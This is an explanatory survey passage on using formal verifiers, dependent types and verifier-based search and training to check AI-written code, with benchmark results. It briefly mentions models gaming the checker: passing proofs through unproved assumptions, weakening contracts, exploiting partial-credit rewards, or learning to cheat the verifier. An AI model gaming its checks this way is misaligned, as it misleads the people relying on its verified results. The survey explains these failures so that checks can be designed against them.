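Dafny would reject `Max` if we deleted the line stating the invariant that `m` is at least as large as each of the first `n` elements. The code would run as before and still be correct on every non-empty list, but Dafny could no longer prove the postcondition.

No tool can avoid such rejections entirely. In 1953 Henry Rice published a theorem about questions on what programs compute, such as "does this program sort its input?" No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program finishes and returns a sorted version of its input. For any program *p* that needs no input, we could build a new program that runs *p*, discards its result, and then sorts its own input by a method known to be correct. The new program sorts correctly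 exactly when *p* finishes, so the tool could be used to tell whether *p* finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every such program.

A verifier is designed to accept a program only when it has a proof, so it inevitably fails to accept some correct programs. Rice's theorem does not identify these programs or make any particular program unprovable. A person or an AI can often get a correct program accepted by adding hints or rewriting the code. Even with good invariants, the formulas may be of a kind that no algorithm can always decide. Zhao and colleagues note that the solver may then run without stopping or return "unknown".

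When the verifier rejects a program, the AI has to work out whether the code is wrong, the contract requires something the specifier did not intend, or the proof lacks a hint. The Dafny guide warns that it can be hard to tell whether the code really doesn't match the contract or Dafny was not "clever" enough to find the proof.

In Yu and Martins's experiment, an AI system produced four programs for each of 73 programming tasks, using either arrays or lists and either loops or recursion. All 292 programs passed tests based on the tasks' examples. Why3 verified 96 of them at first, and 154 (52.7%) after the AI had revised the proof hints twice. The 58 programs that gained a proof kept the same contract and were supposed to keep the same behaviour, so their first proofs seem to have failed because of the hints, not the code. The other 138 programs may be correct or may contain faults that the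 tests missed.

The way the AI wrote the program also affected whether the proof succeeded. The best of the four styles led to a verified program for 44 tasks, and trying all four raised this to 49. If a proof fails, the AI can therefore try a different program for the same contract, with no extra work for the specifier.

### Proofs that stop working

An unchanged program may pass one version of a verifier and fail the next. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) gives the example of a function that adds two fractions, which verified in Dafny 3.13.1 but not in version 4. Even in the older version, adding a line that computed an unused value made the proof fail.

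Such failures come from the way the solver searches for a proof. Every fact it has gives it more steps to try, and it chooses among them partly by rules of thumb and partly at random. Renaming a variable can change which steps it tries, and it may then run out of time. Dafny has a command that measures this by repeating a proof with renamed variables, reordered definitions and new random choices. An improved version of the fraction function failed two of five such attempts. The Dafny team then moved three steps of the argument into separate lemmas, so that the solver had fewer facts to consider at a time. This version passed all five attempts and verified in all five versions of Dafny the team tried.

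Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, in *Mariposa* (2023), tested 17,043 solver queries in a similar way. About 2.6% of the queries from projects in Dafny and a related language, F\*, were unstable, which means the outcome could change after edits that didn't affect the query's meaning. That share is small, but a large project can generate many thousands of queries. They also found that some projects became less stable when the solver was upgraded. According to Dafny's *Why do I need to keep using an old version of Z3?*, the team went without bug fixes for a time and kept an old solver because newer ones did worse on many of Dafny's queries.

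People disagree about how far brittleness can be fixed. The Dafny team says it is inevitable when an expressive language is combined with automatic proof, but that careful programming can greatly reduce it. Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, argue in a 2026 poster that most of it comes from engineering problems that verifier developers could fix. Their view gets some support from *Cazamariposas*, a tool that diagnoses unstable queries and repaired 70% of those its developers tried.

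AI may make the repairs faster. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes some memory-handling code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The code had not changed, but the latest prover could no longer prove it. Ochem expected the repair to take several days. He gave the code to an AI agent with a few general hints, and it finished in about an hour, mostly spent waiting for the prover. A further session cut the time limit for each proof from 600 seconds to 120.

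Ochem is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and this is his own account of a single case. The code also already contained most of the reasoning behind the original proof, which made the task easier. Still, the task suits an AI well because the prover reports exactly which steps fail and, if the contract stays the same, nobody has to review the new hints.

### What a yes depends on

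A successful proof is only as good as the things it takes for granted. Together these are called the *trusted base*, and for a program verified in Dafny it includes:

- the contract and every definition it uses;
- any unproved assumptions, including contracts for libraries or operating-system services whose code nobody has verified;
- the verifier, including the translation to Boogie and the solver;
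- the compiler that turns the verified program into code that runs;
- the hardware and the rest of the environment;
- any unverified code that calls the program, which has to meet the precondition.

The solver is a large program, and Zhao and colleagues point out that Z3 has a history of bugs. A bug could lead the verifier to accept a false statement. They contrast this with Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every proof, so there is much less code to trust.

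The rules also have to match how the machine does arithmetic. Hoare considered three ways a computer might handle a number that grows too large: the program could stop, the number could stay at the maximum, or it could wrap around to zero. A proof that *x* + 1 is greater than *x* is valid for ordinary arithmetic but fails if numbers wrap around. Dafny's `int` type has no maximum, so it avoids this problem. Verus verifies programs in Rust, whose usual number types have fixed sizes, so the AI has to show that each result fits in its type.

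Hoare hoped that people would eventually prove the compiler and the hardware correct as well. Until then, testing can check parts of the trusted base that the proof leaves out. Ochem recommends inspecting the compiled code and allowing for faults in the prover. SPARK can also run the conditions used in the proof as ordinary checks during testing. If a check fails on a real input, something in the trusted base is wrong, such as the compiler or an assumption about the environment.

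## How can a type state what a program must do?

In most programming languages, every function has a type, which is a small specification. The type `List Int → List Int` describes a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns another. A type checker rejects a function declared with this type if it returns a word, but not if it returns the list unsorted, so the type is too weak to specify sorting. Some languages allow much more precise types, which can express everything in a Dafny contract.

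### From ordinary types to dependent types

A *refinement type* is an ordinary type with a condition attached. In Lean, `{ n : Int // n > 0 }` is the type of whole numbers greater than zero, and `//` means "such that". If a function that splits a bill among `n` people uses this type for `n`, the checker rejects any call that might pass 0.

*Type signatures as the human-AI contract*, a discussion on a forum for the Scala language, describes a division function that accepts only non-zero divisors. The function needs no test for division by zero and no check while it runs. But a number that a user types in could be zero, so the program still has to check it once, on entry.

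A dependent type can mention other values in the program. In Lean, `Vector α n` is the type of sequences of exactly `n` elements, each of type `α`. The function that joins two sequences has this type:

```lean
append : Vector α m → Vector α n → Vector α (m + n)
```

The checker would reject a function that returned only the first sequence, because the result would have `m` elements instead of `m + n`. But a function that put the sequences in the wrong order could still have this type, since the length would be right.

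The two terms overlap, because the condition in a refinement type may also mention other values. People usually speak of refinement types when the conditions are simple enough for a solver to check automatically. Lean also allows conditions that a solver can't check automatically, but someone may then have to supply a proof.

### Guarantees that need no proof

Even without conditions, a type can rule out many programs. A function of type `List α → List α` that has to work for every type `α` can reverse the list, drop the first element or return an empty list. It can't add 1 to the elements, because they might not be numbers, and it can't create new elements, so every element of the output must come from the input.

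The function can't compare or inspect the elements either, so its choice of which to return can depend only on the length of the list. For any function *g* applied to each element,

*f*(map *g* *xs*) = map *g* (*f*(*xs*)).

Changing the elements before or after running *f* gives the same result. If *f* turns [0,1,2] into [2,0], it must turn ["a","b","c"] into ["c","a"]. A single test on [0,1,2] therefore shows what *f* does to every list of three elements, of any type. Philip Wadler called such results "theorems for free" in 1989. They hold only if the function always finishes and can't find out the type of its elements while running. TypeScript, for example, lets functions check the type.

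A sorting function can't have this type, because it has to compare elements. If it takes the comparison as an extra argument, it still can't return elements that weren't in the input, but it can drop or repeat those that were.

Adding one simple condition can be enough to specify a function completely. Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama (2015), in *Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types*, give this type for a function that makes `n` copies of `x`:

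```
replicate :: n: Nat → x: α → {List α | len ν = n}
```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 up, and `ν` stands for the result. The condition restricts only the length of the list, but the list can contain only copies of `x` because the function has no other value of type `α` available.

### A program as a proof

Dependent types can express conditions like those in a contract because of the *Curry–Howard correspondence* between programs and proofs. It treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a value of that type.

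| Statement | What a proof consists of |
|---|---|
| *A* and *B* | A proof of *A* paired with a proof of *B* |
| *A* implies *B* | A function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B* |
| *P*(*n*) for every *n* | A function that takes any *n* and returns a proof of *P*(*n*) |
| Some *m* satisfies *P* | A value *m* paired with a proof of *P*(*m*) |
| A contradiction | Nothing, because the type has no values |

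For example, every whole number has a larger one. To prove this, one can write a function that takes `n` and returns a larger number:

```lean
def larger (n : Nat) : { m : Nat // m > n } :=
  ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
```

The brackets pair the answer, `n + 1`, with a proof from Lean's library that `n + 1` is larger than `n`. Lean checks the proof just by checking that the function has its stated type. Manna and Waldinger used the same connection between proofs and programs in 1978 when they derived a square-root program from a proof that the root exists.

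A function that called itself forever could be declared to return a value of any type, including a proof of a contradiction. Lean therefore requires functions used in proofs to finish.

### The type of a sorting function

In Lean, a function that sorts whole numbers can have this type:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Int) :
    { ys : List Int // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs }
```

It consists of the following parts:

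- `(xs : List Int)` means that the input is a list of whole numbers. Naming it `xs` lets the rest of the type refer to it.
- `{ ys : List Int // ... }` means that the result is a list `ys` packaged with a proof of whatever follows `//`.
- `ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that each number in `ys` is less than or equal to every number after it.
- `∧` means "and".
- `ys.Perm xs` means that `ys` is a rearrangement, or permutation, of `xs`.

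A function can have this type only if it can supply both proofs for every input. The input [2,2,1] shows why several wrong programs cannot:

| Program | Result for [2,2,1] | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the input unchanged | [2,2,1] | `Pairwise` |
| Returns an empty list | [] | `Perm` |
| Drops repeated numbers | [1,2] | `Perm` |
| Replaces every number with 0 | [0,0,0] | `Perm` |

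Lean discards the proofs when it compiles the function, so they don't slow it down. But like the Dafny contract for sorting, the type doesn't limit how much time or memory the function uses.

It also leaves open what happens to records that have the same key. If the function sorts people by age, `Perm` allows two 30-year-olds to appear in either order. A specifier who wants them to keep their original order, which programmers call a *stable* sort, can add this condition:

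```lean
∀ k, ys.filter (·.age == k) = xs.filter (·.age == k)
```

For every age `k`, both lists must contain the same people of that age in the same order. This condition also prevents the function from losing or repeating anyone, so `Perm` is unnecessary.

### Holes with their own goals

An AI that receives only a final verdict has to finish a program before it learns anything. With dependent types, it can leave gaps in the program, called *typed holes*, and the checker reports what each hole must contain. Suppose the AI has written an ordinary list function called `draft`, with no proofs. It can use `draft` to start the sorting function, with an underscore for each missing proof:

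```lean
  ⟨draft xs, _, _⟩
```

In slightly simplified notation, Lean then reports two goals:

```
⊢ (draft xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
⊢ (draft xs).Perm xs
```

The AI can work on each goal separately. If `draft` drops repeated numbers, the AI may prove the goal about order but will never prove the one about rearrangement, which suggests where the mistake is. Sometimes a mistake produces an obviously false goal. If the AI tried `n` as the answer in `larger`, it would have to prove `n > n`. In harder cases, it may be unclear whether a goal is false or just difficult to prove.

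Programs could use such goals to write code before language models were able to. Synquid, the system that Polikarpova and colleagues built, searches for a program that has a given refinement type. It finds `replicate` as follows:

1. The result must have length `n`. Synquid tries the empty list and works out that this is right only when `n` is 0, so it makes that the condition of an `if` statement.
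2. For larger `n`, it considers having `replicate` call itself. To make sure that the program finishes, it allows only a number smaller than `n` in that call. This immediately rules out `n` and `n + 1`, but not `n - 1`.
3. The call with `n - 1` returns a list that is one element too short, so Synquid adds `x` at the front.

This takes a fraction of a second. Rejecting unsuitable parts early matters more as programs grow. Synquid took under two seconds to write a function that inserts a value into a search tree, but over two minutes when Polikarpova and colleagues switched off some of the early checks.

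Synquid can also infer what a missing helper function must do. Polikarpova and colleagues had it write a sorting function using only `foldr`, which combines the elements of a list one at a time. It produced `foldr ?? Nil xs`, where `??` is the missing function. From the types, it inferred that this function had to insert an element into an already sorted list, then wrote it to complete an insertion sort. For other sorting methods, the user has to provide the types of the helper functions, which Polikarpova and colleagues call the creative step.

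Synquid's specification for sorting was too weak, however. It required the output to be in order and to have the same *set* of elements as the input. A set doesn't record repeats, so a function that turned [2,2,1] into [1,2] would satisfy the specification.

### Giving types to a language model

Information about a hole can also help a language model, even though the model doesn't need to search through every possible program. Blinn, Li and colleagues tried giving a model this information in *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (2024), using Hazel, a small research language. In one task, the model had to write the `update` function of a painting app, with the type `(Model, Action) → Model`. The definitions of `Model` and `Action` were in other files. Without them, the model made up plausible actions that the app didn't have.

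The Hazel system looks up the type of the hole, the definitions of any types mentioned in it, and then the types mentioned in those definitions. It adds these to the prompt, along with up to ten existing functions whose types suggest they may be useful. If the model's code still contains errors, the system sends back the error messages and lets the model try again, up to two more times. Blinn and colleagues tested each kind of help on five small apps and found the type definitions particularly useful.

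*Type-constrained decoding* uses types while the model is writing. A language model produces code one token, or short piece of text, at a time. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether any continuation of each proposed token could still give a well-typed program. If not, the system discards the token and the model picks another. In one example, CodeLlama had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` was a number but `parseInt` requires text. Without the constraint, the model closed the brackets and produced code that didn't compile. With the constraint, it added `.toString()` to convert the number to text.

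Mündler and colleagues tested the method with six models on short TypeScript programming tasks. When the models wrote or translated programs, the method reduced compiler errors by 75% on one set of tasks and 52% on another. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% for new programs and 5% for translations, relative to the original rates. When the models repaired code that didn't compile, the share rose by 37%. Writing a new program with the method typically took 39% to 52% longer.

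The gain was small partly because TypeScript's ordinary types specify little of what a program should do, so a program that compiles can still give the wrong answer. The experiment favoured the method, because Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without help and applied the constraint only to new attempts at the others. They did this because their checker covered only part of TypeScript, and they wanted to estimate what a full one could achieve.

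Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same checker to every program, using the same six models, and this time the constraint made the results worse. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 32B, one of the stronger models, passed the tests on 82.3% of attempts without the constraint and 72.3% with it. The unconstrained models did better in all but two comparisons, and the difference in those two was not statistically significant.

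The checker rejected valid programs that used features it didn't support, such as calling a function before defining it. In one task, a model started to call `isPalindrome`, which it would normally have defined further down. The checker blocked the name after `is`, so the model wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether something is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. Without the checker's constraints, one model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled. The checker would have rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

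Biagiola and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted every valid file in TOML, a simple format for configuration files. This syntax-only checker improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. It therefore seems safer, for a language as complicated as TypeScript, to let the model write freely and apply the constraint only if the program fails to compile. Both TypeScript experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones may make too few type errors to benefit much.

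### Should people write types instead of prompts?

Richard Eisenberg, who works on the compilers for Haskell and OCaml, made the case for dependent types in Signals and Threads' *The Future of Programming* (2023), a podcast interview with Ron Minsky of Jane Street. Eisenberg values programming languages because they are precise. A request to return a list "in ascending order" doesn't specify what to do with repeated numbers, but a type can. He suggested that a programmer could give ChatGPT the type of a sorting function and use the type checker to verify the answer. People would then have little reason to read the code, as Kleppmann also later argued.

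Minsky doubted that people would write such types, because they are hard to write. He thought the AI would more likely write the type and a person would read it. Eisenberg replied that this was "thin ice". If the person can't tell whether the type is right, nobody knows what the checker has confirmed. Eisenberg's proposal therefore depends on programmers who can at least read dependent types, and few people have learned to. He also acknowledged that proofs take a lot of work and wanted programmers to choose which parts of a program to prove.

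Brooker (2025) agrees that programming is moving closer to specification, but he expects natural language to be the core of future programming languages. He accepts that its ambiguity is a problem.

Simpler types are easier to read, but they leave more out. The programmer who started the Scala discussion says that AI writes over 90% of his code and that he reviews mainly the type signatures. His example is a function that looks up a user:

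```scala
def fetchUser(id: UserId): IO[Either[AppError, User]]
```

He calls this line "complete information". It shows that the function interacts with the outside world and returns either an error or a user, but a function that always returned an error, or always the same user, would have the same type. Another programmer in the discussion agrees that strong types help, but finds that models also do well in weakly typed languages if the tests are good. He says models still sometimes write code that silently ignores errors, whatever instructions he gives.

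Language models have also seen much less code in dependently typed languages than in Python. Blinn and colleagues had the same problem with Hazel. Models borrowed syntax from the better-known OCaml and Elm, so the researchers had to add a short course on Hazel to each prompt. The scarcity of examples may partly explain why models did so much worse in Lean than in Dafny on the vericoding benchmark, but Dafny's solver also does more of the proving.

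### Inside the type or in a separate theorem?

Putting a property in a type can make the code harder to write. Suppose a program joins sequences of lengths `n` and `m` and gets a `Vector α (n + m)`, but the next function requires a `Vector α (m + n)`. The lengths are equal, but Lean doesn't automatically treat the types as the same. The programmer or the AI has to insert a proof that `n + m` equals `m + n` into code that only moves data around.

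One can avoid this by giving the function an ordinary type and proving the property separately:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Int) : List Int := ...

theorem sort_correct (xs : List Int) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs := ...
```

The two forms have the same mathematical content and are easy to convert into each other. With a separate theorem, people can run and test `sort` before anyone has proved it correct. They can later add a theorem about stability without changing the code that calls `sort`. A theorem can also cover several functions at once, as the zlib theorem covers both compression and decompression.

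But Lean will compile `sort` whether or not the theorem exists, so someone has to check that the theorem exists and is about the function the program actually uses. If the property is part of the type, the function can't return a list without the proof, unless someone has used `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The type also gives the AI the property as a goal while it is writing the function.

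*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, combines the two approaches. One task is to remove the element at a given position from an array. One of the function's arguments is a proof that the position exists, so the precondition is part of the function's type. A separate postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter, with the elements before that position unchanged and those after it moved one place toward the start, and a theorem states that the function meets it. Callers therefore can't ask for a position that doesn't exist, and they get back an ordinary array they can pass to any other function that takes one.

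## How do search and training use the checker's verdict, and how far have they got?

Test runners, program verifiers and type checkers all accept or reject a program. Developers can use that verdict to choose among a model's many attempts, guide its next attempt, or train it. In most experiments so far, people fixed the specification in advance and the AI wrote the code, the proof or both.

### Trying many times

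In *sample and filter*, the model writes many programs independently and the developer keeps one that the checker accepts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
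| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Choosing among many programs weakens the evidence from a test suite, but not from a proof. If the verifier works correctly, a program accepted on the thousandth attempt meets the specification just as surely as one accepted on the first.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using it with an average over tasks can be misleading. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gave models competition problems with finished Rust code and a Verus contract, and asked for the missing proof. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 solved 10.5% with one attempt at each and 20.5% with ten. If its chance had been 10.5% on every problem, ten attempts would have solved 67%. Its chance of success must have been close to zero on most of the problems.

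### Learning from counterexamples

In *counterexample-guided synthesis*, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced in 2006, a generator looks for a program that is correct on a set of inputs, and a verifier looks for an input on which that program fails. Each failing input, called a counterexample, joins the set, and the two steps repeat until the verifier proves that no such input exists.

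Suppose the task is to return the larger of two whole numbers, *x* and *y*. The specification requires the result to be at least *x*, at least *y*, and equal to one of them. The generator can use `x`, `y`, addition and `if`, and it tries shorter programs first.

| Round | Inputs (*x*, *y*) collected so far | Program that fits them | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `x` | Fails on (0, 1) |
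| 2 | (0, 1) | `y` | Fails on (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | `x + y` | Fails on (1, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | `if x > y then x else y` | Correct on every input |

The generator found a program that works for all whole numbers after seeing only three pairs. Each pair ruled out many programs at once. For example, (1, 1) excludes `x + y` and every longer sum, such as `x + y + y`.

A language model can take the generator's place. The model may forget an earlier counterexample, but the developer can run each new program on the collected inputs before calling the slower verifier. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can pass Dafny's counterexamples back to a model. Dafny can produce counterexamples for only some failed proofs, and they do not always reveal a bug. A counterexample may describe a loop state that the program never reaches, in which case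 the code may be correct and the loop invariant too weak.

### Repairing from error messages

Even when a verifier gives no counterexample, it reports which obligation it could not prove and where in the file that obligation arose. In a repair loop, the model receives its last attempt with these messages and writes a new version. Xie and colleagues compared repair with independent attempts on the same 200 problems. GPT-5.5 solved 48.5% after up to ten rounds of repair, more than twice the 20.5% it solved with ten independent attempts. The gains from repair shrank over the rounds, from 7 percentage points in the second to 1.5 in the tenth.

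Weaker models benefit less from repairing programs using the checker's error messages. In the *ALGOVERI* experiments of Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny over 15 rounds of repair, while the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B made little progress after about the third. For the same number of generated programs, GPT-OSS-120B did no better with repair than by starting afresh each time, and long repair chains often did worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model was using the error messages as little more than extra context for another guess.

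The language also affects which errors a model works on during repair. In Dafny, Gemini fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and then worked on the proof. In Verus, which adds its own rules to Rust's, Gemini was still making syntax errors at the end. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist.

AxDafny also records lessons from earlier attempts and rejects any attempt that removes part of the contract. Breen and colleagues tested it on 250 competition problems they had translated into Dafny with formal contracts. It produced verified programs for 56.4% of them within 20 attempts, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 on its own with one attempt per problem. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from the extra attempts.

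### Training the model on the verdict

Search leaves the model as it was. *Reinforcement learning* changes the model so that the kinds of attempts that succeeded become more likely. Let *v*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the checker accepts attempt *y* at task *x*, and 0 if it does not. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the aim is to choose θ to maximise the expected reward

*J*(θ) = E[*v*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* is a task drawn at random from the training set and *y* is an attempt by the model with those parameters. Since the reward is always 0 or 1, *J*(θ) is simply the model's average chance of success.

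To learn which changes would raise it, the training program has to look at actual attempts. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) says that developers usually do this with a method called GRPO. The model makes *k* attempts at the same task, and the program compares each reward with the average for the group:

*A*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ − (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₖ)/*k*.

GRPO also rescales these values, which does not change their signs. Training makes attempts with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its *A*ᵢ before rescaling is 7/8 and each of the others has −1/8. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every *A*ᵢ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

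A group of *k* attempts, each with probability *p* of success, contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ − *p*ᵏ. For eight attempts, this probability is 99% when *p* is 50%, 57% when *p* is 10%, and less than 8% when *p* is 1%. On hard tasks, a developer can therefore use most of the computing budget on attempts that leave the model unchanged.

### Getting the first successes

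One remedy is to begin with easier tasks. As the model improves on them, it may start to solve harder ones often enough for training to work there too. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all the same and draws other tasks instead. This keeps uninformative groups out of each update, but it does not help the model with tasks it never solves.

Partial credit gives the model something to learn from before its first complete success. For example, the reward could be the share of proof obligations that the verifier accepts. But some obligations are easier to meet than others. If a developer gave half the reward for sorted output and half for output with the same elements as the input, a program that always returned an empty list would earn half the reward on any non-empty input. The model might learn to write that program and never learn to sort.

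Developers can also show the model worked examples, if they have enough. Examples in Verus were scarce, so AlphaVerus, a 2024 system, translated programs from Dafny. Bursuc and colleagues describe it as a self-improving system that repeats the translation and uses the verifier's feedback.

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained small models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, first to imitate Dafny examples and then, through reinforcement learning, to earn rewards based on the verifier's verdict. They found only about 1,200 usable Dafny programs online, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate Python programs into Dafny and write specifications for them, with up to ten repairs after failed proofs. This gave them about 20,000 functions. After imitation alone, even the smallest model wrote Dafny that verified more often than the Dafny written by the commercial models they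 tested. Reinforcement learning improved the results further, including on programs that chain several functions together.

Unusually, these models were given code and had to write a specification for it. Because a verifier also accepts specifications that are too weak, Yan and colleagues measured the share of the models' specifications that were stronger than the AI-written references. That share grew with reinforcement learning.

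A model can also write its own practice tasks. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model proposes formal specifications, tries to write code that meets them, and trains on the verifier's verdicts, which also guide its next set of proposals. Nobody has to supply correct solutions, because the verifier checks each program directly against the proposed specification. The specifications are only for practice, so they don't have to express anyone's intent, but they do have to be suitably difficult, because attempts at an impossible one always fail and attempts at a trivial one always succeed.

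More recent projects give the model the verifier's messages during training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model on Dafny tasks, first with one attempt per task and then with several turns of feedback. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* also audits the submitted program, and the audit can override the verifier's verdict to keep the model from learning to cheat.

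Zhao and colleagues note that most of the best results in verified coding still come from search with general-purpose models, not from training a model on a verifier's feedback. Those models may also have had such training, but their developers publish little about it.

### The vericoding benchmark

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published the largest test of vericoding up to that time. It contains 12,504 formal specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. About half are new, and many of those are AI translations from another language. They then removed specifications that did not compile or failed other quality checks, which left 10,868.

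Nine models were given the specifications and asked to write code with a proof. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten for a difficult set on arithmetic with very large numbers, and received the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
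| Lean | 2,361 | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The table leaves out 4,006 Lean tasks that Bursuc and colleagues reported separately because their specifications were weaker. At least one model solved 42% of those.

The 82% is higher than a developer could have expected from any one model. It is still meaningful, because a developer can run all nine and keep whatever passes the verifier.

Success rates differ between languages even on similar problems. On tasks based on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the share that at least one model solved was 93% in Dafny, 26% in Verus and 8% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus may be harder because it requires extra proofs about Rust's fixed-size numbers. For Lean, they suggest that the models had learned the language mostly from mathematics, and that they received the remaining goals only five times, whereas people who write Lean proofs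 check them constantly.

Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether adding a prose description would help models solve the Dafny and Verus versions of tasks from VERINA. It made no significant improvement. The share of tasks solved by at least one model fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. This may mean that a formal specification already tells the model everything it needs.

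Xie and colleagues got a different result when they asked only for code and judged it with tests. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 77.4% of problems from the contract alone, 84.5% from the contract with the prose description, and 97.5% from the prose alone. The researchers think prose worked better because models were trained on many programming problems in prose and few in formal notation. Models also copied number types that exist only in Verus specifications into the code, which then did not compile. Competition problems are widely discussed online, so a familiar description may help a model reproduce a known solution, which a description of a new program would not do.

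Bursuc and colleagues inspected five verified programs for each combination of language and task source, about 120 in all. They estimated that 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The Verus translations had often lost requirements, while some of the weak Lean specifications were already weak in the original source. The sample gave small and large sources equal weight, so one can't simply subtract 24% from the success rates. Weak specifications are also easier to satisfy, so they may be more common among solved tasks than in the whole benchmark.

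### From filling in hints to writing whole programs

DafnyBench, a benchmark from 2024, requires less of the model. Its 782 programs come with the code and the contract, and the model has to restore the invariants and assertions that the verifier needs. Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 68% for Claude 3 Opus alone in June 2024 to 96% for several models together in their own tests. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%. In 2026, AxDafny reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 68.5% with a single attempt and no repair.

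Yan and colleagues doubted that DafnyBench still measured progress well, because their small models beat much larger ones on it after a little training. Zhao and colleagues thought easy tasks had inflated scores on the vericoding benchmark, and objected that the same problem could have a demanding contract in one language and an undemanding one in another. ALGOVERI has 77 textbook algorithms, such as balanced search trees and shortest paths through a network, with equivalent contracts in all three languages.

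| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

The models did reasonably well on sorting and basic data structures but poorly on graph algorithms, where a proof has to account for the whole graph, not just the part the code is working on. Dafny remained the easiest language for both models even with equivalent contracts, so easier contracts can't fully explain its lead in the earlier benchmark.

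These scores count only programs that also passed an AI judge, which rejected verified programs that did not use the requested algorithm. This lowered Gemini's score in Dafny from 55.8% to 40.3%. Some of the rejected programs had passed verification by using unproved assumptions. Others met the contract without such assumptions but left out a step that makes the algorithm fast.

Breen and colleagues found the same weakness when they compiled AxDafny's verified programs to Python and ran them on the original competition's tests, which limit time and memory. Of the verified solutions, 32 of 75 passed for easy problems and 6 of 52 for medium problems. All the failures came from exceeding the time or memory limits rather than giving a wrong answer. Dafny's translation to Python accounts for some of the slowness, but the contracts also gave the AI no reason to prefer a fast method over one that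 was easier to prove correct.

Scores rose faster on VERINA, the set of 189 Lean tasks, than on any of these benchmarks. When Ye and colleagues released it in 2025, the best model they tested proved fewer than 5% of the theorems in one attempt. Later that year, at least one of Bursuc and colleagues' models solved 25% of the tasks. Harmonic, a company that develops AI for mathematics, claimed that its Aristotle system had reached 96.8%, according to Zhao and colleagues.

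In May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026), another AI company, announced a score of 100% for its Aleph system, "independently confirmed by benchmark authors". The announcement does not name the authors, quote them or describe what they checked. It does not say whether Aleph wrote the code and specifications or only the proofs. Harmonic had reported errors in 10% of VERINA's specifications. A false theorem cannot be proved, so a score of 100% suggests either that the errors only made specifications too weak or that someone had corrected the tasks.

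### One set of problems, scores from 7% to 100%

VeriContest has 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Researchers have used these problems in several ways, which makes it easier to see why published scores differ so much.

| Given to the AI | Written by the AI | Model | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Code | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 97.5% |
| Description | Specification, code and proof | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6.8% |
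| Contract and code | Verus proof | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 13.8% |
| Contract and code | Verus proof | GPT-5.5 | 1, plus up to 10 repairs | 48.5% of 200 problems |
| Contract and code | Verus proof | Claude Opus 5.5 | Up to 10 | 98% of the 50 problems with the longest proofs |
| Contract, code and description | Lean proof | Claude Opus 5.5 | Up to 40 | 100% |

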